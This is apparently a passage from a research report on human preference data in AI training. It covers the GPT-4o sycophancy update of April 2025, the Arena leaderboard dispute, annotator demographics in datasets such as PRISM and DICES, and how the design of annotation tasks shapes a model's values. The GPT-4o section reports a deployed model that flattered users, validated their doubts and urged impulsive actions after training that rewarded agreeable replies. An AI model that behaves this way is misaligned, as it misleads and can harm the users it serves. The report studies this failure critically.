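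These results come from simulated users who behave exactly as the method assumes, and real users may not. All the attentive users in the simulation shared one standard, because a single reward model made their choices. If everyone has made the same number of choices, keeping the top 80% of users means dropping the fifth who picked model A least often. Some of them may be careful users who prefer the other model's style. For example, if A is the warmer model, the filter could remove users who consistently want blunt advice.

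The company also has to show users responses from a weaker model, which makes the product slightly worse. The method is probably most practical when the company already wants to compare an old version with a new one. Even then, it measures attention and doesn't show whether an attentive user has noticed a factual error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them, even when a more honest response would serve them better. It became a public problem for OpenAI when the company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

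The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory (information retained from a user's earlier chats) and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift.

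A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a draft of their presentation. A candid reply scores 2 on the main reward signal and 1 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 1 and 3. If the thumbs signal counts for a quarter as much as the main one, the candid reply wins by 2.25 to 1.75. If they count equally, the flattering reply wins by 4 to 3. Nobody has to reward flattery on purpose. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

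OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and gives no results from training the same model without the thumbs signal. In an earlier account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it trains models. How heavily OpenAI weighted the clicks, and what else it changed at the same time, may therefore have mattered more than the decision to use them. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

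Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems. It also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users trying a new version with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

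The A/B tests were a weak check for flattery. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so they relied partly on the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and also do well in the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt that night, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and this took about 24 hours.

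OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, take expert testers' impressions more seriously, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, though none of these commitments required it to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Considering long-term satisfaction should help with advice whose value becomes clear later, but users can stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

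### Private testing and unequal data on Arena

Arena turns users' votes into a public ranking, using the Bradley-Terry model to calculate each AI model's score. Developers want to rank highly because customers and journalists follow the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and argued that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models unusually rarely.

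Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the scores and publish only the model they chose. The researchers found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic labs.

Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates quality, because the highest score is often partly due to luck. Cohere submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of around 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. If a developer entered 27 identical models with margins that wide, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

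Singh and colleagues also ran simulations but reported the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers chose to build into the simulation. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point advantage means winning less than 52% of comparisons, while a 100-point advantage means winning 64%.

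Arena also objected that the scores of Cohere's identical models differed by no more than chance would allow. That is true, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from chance. Arena's stronger point is that new votes correct for luck, so any advantage that remains must come from voters preferring that version. That preference doesn't show that the version is better at what most customers need.

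The second complaint was about data. Developers whose models appear more often receive more prompts, which they can use to improve later models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%.

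Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several of them. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its data, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and 38.6% with open-weight models included, which is close to Arena's figure.

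To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. They tested them on Arena Hard, whose prompts also come from the site. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

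The paper calls this a relative gain of 112% and interprets it as a sign of overfitting. Arena pointed out that a language model had judged the responses, so the experiment didn't measure a gain with real voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena Hard because its results correlate very closely with the site's rankings, but that correlation may weaken once developers train on similar prompts. The flat MMLU score doesn't prove that the improvement was superficial either, because training on real users' requests could make a model better at conversation without teaching it more facts. A test on conversations from a different product would help show whether the model had overfitted.

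Some of the advantage could come from seeing the questions early. In Cohere's sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. The prompts also reflect who visits the site. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the remaining models' ranking, because the scoring assumes that models are compared under the same conditions over time. But the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left early might have done much better or worse on the later prompts, yet its old results still affect its opponents' scores. In a simulation with four models, retiring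 one halfway through changed the final ranking.

### Arena after the dispute

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many as its systems could handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But it accepted some of the criticism and promised to list retired models and mark some scores as provisional. Arena, then called LMArena, updated its policy on 27 May, about a month after the paper appeared (LMArena, 2025).

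Under the 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that developers tested privately now has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after its release. Developers that give Arena's users early access to a model must confirm in writing that they will release the same one. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the score.

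But Arena did not adopt the paper's two main recommendations, to publish every private score and strictly limit private variants. Developers can still test several versions, withdraw any of them and keep the results private. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests, so a company that tests more models still learns more about what voters ask. Arena's scoring formula corrects for showing some models more often than others, but it doesn't equalize the data developers receive.

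In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations based on users' feedback to AI labs and other companies. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports annualised revenue of more than $100 million and a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks as agents, as well as which responses people prefer.

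The labs that Arena ranks are also potential customers, which gives it a financial reason to keep them happy. There is no public evidence that paying Arena improves a model's rank. Arena has published its ranking code but releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can check only some of its work.

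## Who are the annotators, and whom should they represent?

Arena's voters are self-selected, but a developer that hires annotators can choose them. Few developers say much about whom they chose. NVIDIA published the percentage of HelpSteer3-Preference annotators from each country, and OpenAI's demographic figures for InstructGPT's annotators came from the 19 who answered a voluntary survey. Commercial vendors seldom publish even that much. Developers and vendors do have a place to record this information, since *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics.

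Researchers who recruit annotators themselves tend to publish more about them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes detailed profiles of people who rated chatbot responses. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) records the backgrounds of people who judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two actions was preferable in everyday dilemmas.

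| Dataset | Annotators | Where they were from | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 77 countries and regions | Qualifications required for some tasks |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, work, English proficiency |
| DICES (main part) | 104 after quality checks | United States | Age, gender, race, education |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 550 | Mostly the United States and England | Age, gender |

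Party politics is missing from all four, though PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, includes it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a commercial model's annotators leaned left or right, even though some of those annotators judge its answers to political questions.

### How platform rules shape the pool

A platform's rules exclude many people before anyone sees a task. Country limits are often used in place of language tests. To get annotators with similar English, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand emotions, accepted only residents of the UK and the US, which excluded fluent speakers in India or Nigeria. PRISM had no such limit but did require English. Its participants from Asia and Africa are therefore English speakers who do paid tasks online, and their views may be unusual for their countries.

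Requiring a degree makes sense for checking a chemistry answer, but if the same graduates also judge tone, the model learns the tone that graduates like. Approval scores favour people with a long history on the platform. The Brexit study described earlier required 1,000 completed tasks, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. If some buyers reject work because it differs from the majority's, requiring a high approval score also selects for people who rarely dissent. A platform is also limited to hiring people who can receive money through the banks or payment services it uses.

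Even without such rules, an open call attracts whoever is already on the platform. When Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM, most of Prolific's workers outside the UK and the US were in Europe and North America. They therefore ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places.

### PRISM: does it matter whom you ask?

PRISM ran in November and December 2023. Of the 1,500 participants, 300 came from the UK and 300 from the US, in samples designed to match each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. Everyone received £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. Despite the quotas, the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

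Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, described their values, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. They then had six conversations with models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that divided people in their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

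Kirk and colleagues did not tell participants what made a reply good, because they wanted to learn what people thought. They also instructed the models to stay within 50 words so that length would influence the scores less. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies, each linked to an anonymised participant profile.

Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their values, rating this at 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides.

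The models' ranking depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, another small model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones, while the reverse was true of Claude 2.

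Some of these changes could be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. The 900 participants from outside the two census samples were spread over several regions, so each regional ranking probably depends on no more than a few hundred people. People from different places also asked different questions. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. The researchers partly allowed for this by using equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also found that some people disagreed about replies to nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which both religious and irreligious participants asked.

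In a simulation, the researchers tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a group from the US sample, found the model that the group rated highest, and calculated how much the whole sample liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited other people badly, and groups of 100 men chose models that were worse for the population than those chosen by mixed groups of 100. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 White participants chose models that were better for the population on average but worse for participants who weren't White. This loss doesn't show in the average because most of the sample was White.

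No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others.

In September 2025, 530 of the participants returned for a second experiment. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the original feedback to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a separate profile for each person. Without knowing which model was which, participants compared these two with the original Llama and a version given a written description of the user.

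| Model | Chosen after the first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings and a personal profile | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% |

After full conversations, participants rated the personalised model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one, so most of the improvement came from the pooled feedback. Kirk and colleagues emphasise that this feedback came from a diverse population, but they did not train a model on feedback from a narrower group, so the experiment can't show that diversity caused the improvement. The two trained models also wrote longer replies, which participants tended to prefer, and the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for length. Shorter replies also seem to explain most of the poor result for written descriptions.

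### DICES: who thinks a conversation is unsafe?

Most annotation projects collect three to five judgements per item, which is too few to compare groups. For the main part of DICES, Aroyo and colleagues had every annotator judge all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers from four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. They later removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. (A second part covers 990 conversations, with annotators from the US and India.)

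The annotators answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. If an annotator answered yes to any question about a conversation, the researchers counted that annotator's judgement as "unsafe". Of all judgements, 33% were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

An in-house safety expert had also labelled every conversation, and five other experts had checked the labels. The annotators' majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would therefore be much more permissive than one trained on the experts' labels.

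The groups differed in how much their own members agreed, but the order depended on the measure. Latino annotators agreed most by a chance-corrected score, while White annotators agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Multiracial annotators agreed least by this second measure, though there were just 13 of them.

Even this unusually large dataset gives only a rough estimate of a group's view of a single conversation. If a third of the 23 Black annotators call a conversation unsafe, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. The data is better for finding patterns across many conversations.

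### Differences between groups and within them

Findings from other datasets conflict on how much annotators' backgrounds matter. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels for sexism in tweets. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators, and 0.46 times as high for Latino annotators as for White annotators. Gender and age made no significant difference. If a White annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have an 85% chance and a Latino annotator a 32% chance.

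Yet differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in the labels. Most tweets were evidently so clearly sexist or so clearly harmless that an annotator's background could hardly change the label. Background matters mainly for borderline tweets. If a White annotator has a 99% chance of calling a tweet sexist, for example, the same odds ratio raises a Black annotator's chance only to 99.8%.

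Taubenfeld and colleagues found much smaller differences. In each of their 2,262 dilemmas, one action showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and the other did not. A manager might ask, for instance, whether to admit being afraid of layoffs or hide it from the team. Ten of the 550 annotators judged each dilemma. Americans, English people and everyone else all chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Men chose it 43% of the time and women 41%. The largest gap for empathy was by age. People under 35 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, while older groups chose it 41% or 42% of the time.

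This is good evidence against large, general differences between Americans and English people in the advice they favour. It is only weak evidence about people in other countries, who made only about 7% of the judgements. Averages over hundreds of dilemmas can also hide disagreement, because two groups could each choose empathy 42% of the time but in different dilemmas.

Averages can also hide differences within a group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment about women's rights was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, which hides the wide disagreement among the women.

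Annotators can differ widely even on uncontroversial requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 people judged each pair of responses to an open-ended request, and they often split over which was better.

A small difference between groups can still change a trained model. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another prefer the warm reply to the user who is panicking about a presentation, and the rest prefer the blunt one. Two people from the first group will disagree 48% of the time, two from the second 49.5%, and one from each 51%. Knowing someone's group therefore barely helps predict which reply they will choose. But a majority vote would favour the warm reply in the first group and the blunt reply in the second, so a developer who recruits from the second group can get a different model, even though most of the disagreement is within groups.

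This helps explain why rankings in PRISM varied by region, while in other studies demographics have been poor predictors of individual annotators' ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual annotators' ratings in five datasets, including DICES. They gave the model the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with the annotator's ID number.

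For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved predictions somewhat, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Demographics had helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one annotator is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, and the model can learn how he rates.

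Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested a model with specialised parts for different kinds of annotator. It made smaller errors than all the alternatives for every demographic group in a large toxicity dataset, and for most groups in a dataset about offensiveness. On DICES, where demographics had little connection to the ratings, it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model. The model also learned from each annotator's identity, and many annotators appeared in both the training and test data. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for the value of demographics than it first appears, and it doesn't contradict Orlikowski and colleagues' finding about new annotators.

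### Whose judgements do models reproduce?

Language models used in place of human annotators can match the ratings of some groups better than others. Occhipinti and colleagues tested how well 23 open-weight models predicted people's ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. When the models had no information about the annotator, their predictions were closest to the ratings of White, college-educated annotators. For models without instruction training, the gap between White and Black annotators was equivalent to moving more than a third of the predicted ratings by one point on a five-point scale. For models with that training, it was equivalent to moving about a fifth. The models matched men and women equally well.

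Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group often made its predictions less accurate. On average, it moved predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, particularly for offensiveness. This is a serious weakness because developers might use the technique to make up for having few annotators from minority groups.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found uneven results in content moderation. On three datasets, models were least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. In contrast, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found fairly even error rates across groups in three other datasets, with no significant difference in any of its 21 tests. That study compared models with individual people's yes-or-no labels, so differences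 within each group would contribute heavily to the error rate and may make a modest difference between groups hard to detect.

Simulating particular people doesn't work well either. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the conversations that person had just had with four models. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their first choice 69% of the time. GPT-4o's overall ranking of the four models was close to the participants' own, but it swapped the top two. Simulated people may therefore be good enough to tell clearly popular models from unpopular ones, but not to choose between close rivals or learn what a particular person wants.

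### Three views of what annotators are for

If two groups judge a reply differently, the developer has to decide whose judgement should count. Coyne argues that this depends on the annotators' role, which developers rarely state. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under the evidence model, they provide information about something else, such as a fact or a community's standards. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public.

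Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song, and the AI's reply includes an offensive word from them. The table shows how Coyne's three models would apply to deciding whether the reply is offensive. The entry for the evidence model applies if the developer wants to know the community's standards.

| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People who tend to judge as the designers do | A cross-section of the community, or people who know its standards well | A random, representative sample of the public |
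| Wording | Does this reply break company policy? | Would most people in your community find this offensive? | Is this so offensive that the model should not be able to produce it? |
| Gold answers | The designers' own answers | None about offensiveness | None about offensiveness |
| Aggregation | One label, treating dissent as error | The share of people who find it offensive | A voting rule that people can accept as fair |

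Suppose that 35 of 100 annotators find the reply offensive. Under extension, designers who think the reply is acceptable record it as acceptable and retrain the 35 or remove them from the project. Under evidence, the result is 35%, and the developer still has to decide how to respond. It might have the model warn the user before quoting the word. Under authority with a simple majority vote, the public has allowed the reply, and the developer should accept that even if its own staff disagree. A rule that gave more weight to the people whom the word insults could reverse the decision.

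Under extension, the safety experts' labels in DICES are correct by definition, so the annotators' majority was wrong about a third of the conversations. If the aim is instead to learn what the public considers unsafe, the majority made no mistake, and the experts' disagreement with it needs explaining.

Coyne recommends the evidence model for offensiveness, because what counts as offensive depends on what a community believes. For political controversies, such as whether an AI system should take a stance or refuse, Coyne prefers the authority model. Designers can reasonably decide matters of style themselves, since the product is theirs and users have no particular right to a cheerful tone. Factual questions need annotators with relevant knowledge. Coyne therefore suggests separate annotation processes for different qualities.

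The choice also determines whether a developer needs a representative group or a diverse one. If annotators have authority because they represent the public, each group's share should roughly match its share of the population. If they are helping to find out whether a reply causes harm, the people most likely to be harmed may notice things that others miss, so it makes sense to recruit more of them. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have two members on average in a random sample of 100, and none in 13% of such samples.

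Mixing the models can defeat the purpose of asking annotators. A developer that wants to learn the community's standards shouldn't remove annotators for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne finds a mild case of this in InstructGPT. OpenAI chose people who agreed with its researchers, but also asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, a question that makes more sense if the aim is to learn something the researchers don't know. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne compares the combination to a jury, whose verdict people may accept both because it is likely to be right and because the jurors were randomly selected citizens.

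One objection to the authority model is that the company writes the questions, pays the annotators and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that can overrule them, so a company could give its annotators a similar role. This is possible in principle, but the law usually protects an independent agency from the government that created it, and annotators generally have no such protection from the company. Coyne also warns that a company could claim to follow public judgement while keeping control itself, and so seem less responsible for harm than it is.

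### Asking the public directly

Some developers have consulted the public about a model's rules instead of leaving them all to their own staff. In 2023 Anthropic did this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Their method built on Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses against a list of principles, originally written by Anthropic's staff. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region.

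The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements with broad support across groups of voters and left out divisive ones. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test. This was a research model, so the public's list did not replace the one used for Anthropic's products. However, the company later added a principle about disability rights from the project to Claude 3's constitution.

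OpenAI's *Collective alignment* project, published in August 2025, was closer to ordinary annotation. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible responses to questions about values and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI considered changes, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

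In both projects, members of the public could influence the rules, whereas paid annotators usually apply rules written by others. But general principles leave many decisions open. A principle that a model should be impartial and respectful doesn't settle whether the model may quote an offensive lyric, so a language model or the company's staff has to interpret the principle. Paid annotators give much more specific guidance because they judge actual replies.

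Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI as probably a mixture of authority and evidence, since a representative group chose the principles and a language model then applied them. OpenAI's project fits the evidence model better, because the company learned what people thought and then decided for itself which changes to make. Neither company had promised to use the public's choices in its products, so the participants were advisers without authority in Coyne's sense.

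## How does the design of the task change the values a model learns?

Even when annotators are perfectly representative, the developer decides which responses they choose from, which questions they answer, and which parts of their feedback to keep. Each of these decisions can push a model towards particular values, meaning broad priorities such as comfort over candour, or tradition over personal choice. The table gives an example of each decision for the user who is panicking about a presentation, along with the most direct kind of evidence.

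| Design choice | How it could favour the warm reply | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | Every reply on offer is warm | Trained models, with an AI judge making the choices |
| Rating scale | "Acceptable or not" hides a mild preference for bluntness | Trained models, with human ratings |
| Aggregation | A majority vote discards the people who wanted bluntness | Trained models, with human ratings |
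| Guidelines | They ask whether a reply recognises the user's emotions | Trained models for the quality people rate; inference for most other instructions |
| Interface | The question is how the user will feel, not what they will do next | People's choices, and reward models trained on them |

### Annotators can choose only what they see

If a developer samples four replies from one model and all four are warm, annotators can pick the best one but can't record that they wanted a blunt one. The reward model learns which warm replies people prefer and has to extrapolate from those preferences to score other kinds of replies.

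*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study from Meta, tested how often candidate responses leave out what people want. It used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, with secular-rational values. The other contrasts survival values, which put economic and physical security first, with self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

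The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers told the model to reflect different perspectives, then hand-picked one response for each end of a dimension and one balanced response. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions of cultural values.

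The values people chose varied widely within each country but little between countries. The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people fell within the models' range, meaning that their average choices scored at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and people in India 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four options. The researchers had a fair reason to exclude the default, since it usually leaned the same way as the other models and those values would have filled two of the four options. But the result therefore covers only what people preferred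 when they rejected the default. When the default was included, scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

Each person's score is also based on very few choices. Someone who saw 20 prompts would have seen about seven for each dimension, if the two dimensions were equally common, and an American who chose the default at the average rate would have had about three left for each. With so few choices, even people who picked at random would have widely scattered scores. The researchers averaged each model's score over about 21 prompts per dimension, so chance affected those scores much less. Chance therefore explains part of why people's scores varied more than the models' did, but it can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

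The study's results on sets of responses are more relevant to preference data. Developers usually generate each candidate response independently by running the model again on the same prompt. When the researchers generated four responses this way, the set included at least one traditional response for an average of only 15% of prompts across models, and at least one survival response for 30%.

Drawing more responses is an inefficient solution. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent draws have a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 draws, far more than an annotator could compare.

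The researchers instead asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction named none of the four values, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. For the test prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent replies from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. The varied set included one reply that proposed talking through the task and another that defended slowing down. An annotator who wanted a push to get back to work could find a suitable reply only in the varied set.

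### Training on varied candidates

To test whether this changes a trained model, the researchers paired opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate responses. A GPT-4o judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices, using several methods. The table shows the results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after DPO. Each figure is how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original did, so 50% means training had no effect.

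| Value the judge rewarded | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's original responses, from 21 models | Varied responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model with the right instruction provided better training data than 21 models answering separately, probably because similar responses give the judge little basis for choosing between them. The researchers broke ties arbitrarily, so sets of near-identical responses produced nearly random labels.

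The varied candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, training method and model. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples in its prompt, without any training. The paper's text gives a success rate of around 70–90% after training, but the rate for secular-rational values ranged from 55% to 70%.

The same judge chose the preferred responses and scored the trained models. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can learn a known preference from a set of candidates, because any quirk in how the judge rates tradition affects training and testing alike. It doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the result. On 120 comparisons the researchers labelled themselves, the judge was 86% accurate on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. The researchers also note that their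 evidence against independent sampling is stronger than their evidence for the alternative, because they tested the alternative on only two dimensions.

Meta then used varied candidate responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The training experiments, which did not use these annotators' choices, show that the selection of candidates can determine which values a model can learn, but not how much a model would change if ordinary annotators, who also care about accuracy and clarity, chose the responses.

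### Annotator groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on people's ratings while changing one feature of the data at a time. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The model that wrote the responses had no safety filters and was sometimes given instructions, such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy, so many of the responses were offensive.

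Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. The differences the paper reports, 18%, 27% and 44%, are differences in odds. If half of women gave a response at least a certain toxicity rating, about 45% of men would. If half of White participants rated a response as emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, but that is the figure for sensitivity.

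Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. All seven were "uncensored" versions that seldom refuse requests. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

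| Feedback compared | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Women rather than men | Toxicity lower by 0.035 |
| Liberals rather than conservatives | Emotional awareness higher by 0.049 |
| White rather than Black participants | Emotional awareness higher by 0.046 |

These effects are small but statistically clear. Models trained on feedback from groups that saw more emotional awareness in the responses showed less of it themselves. A plausible explanation is that lenient raters approve weaker responses, and training on their ratings teaches the model to produce similar ones.

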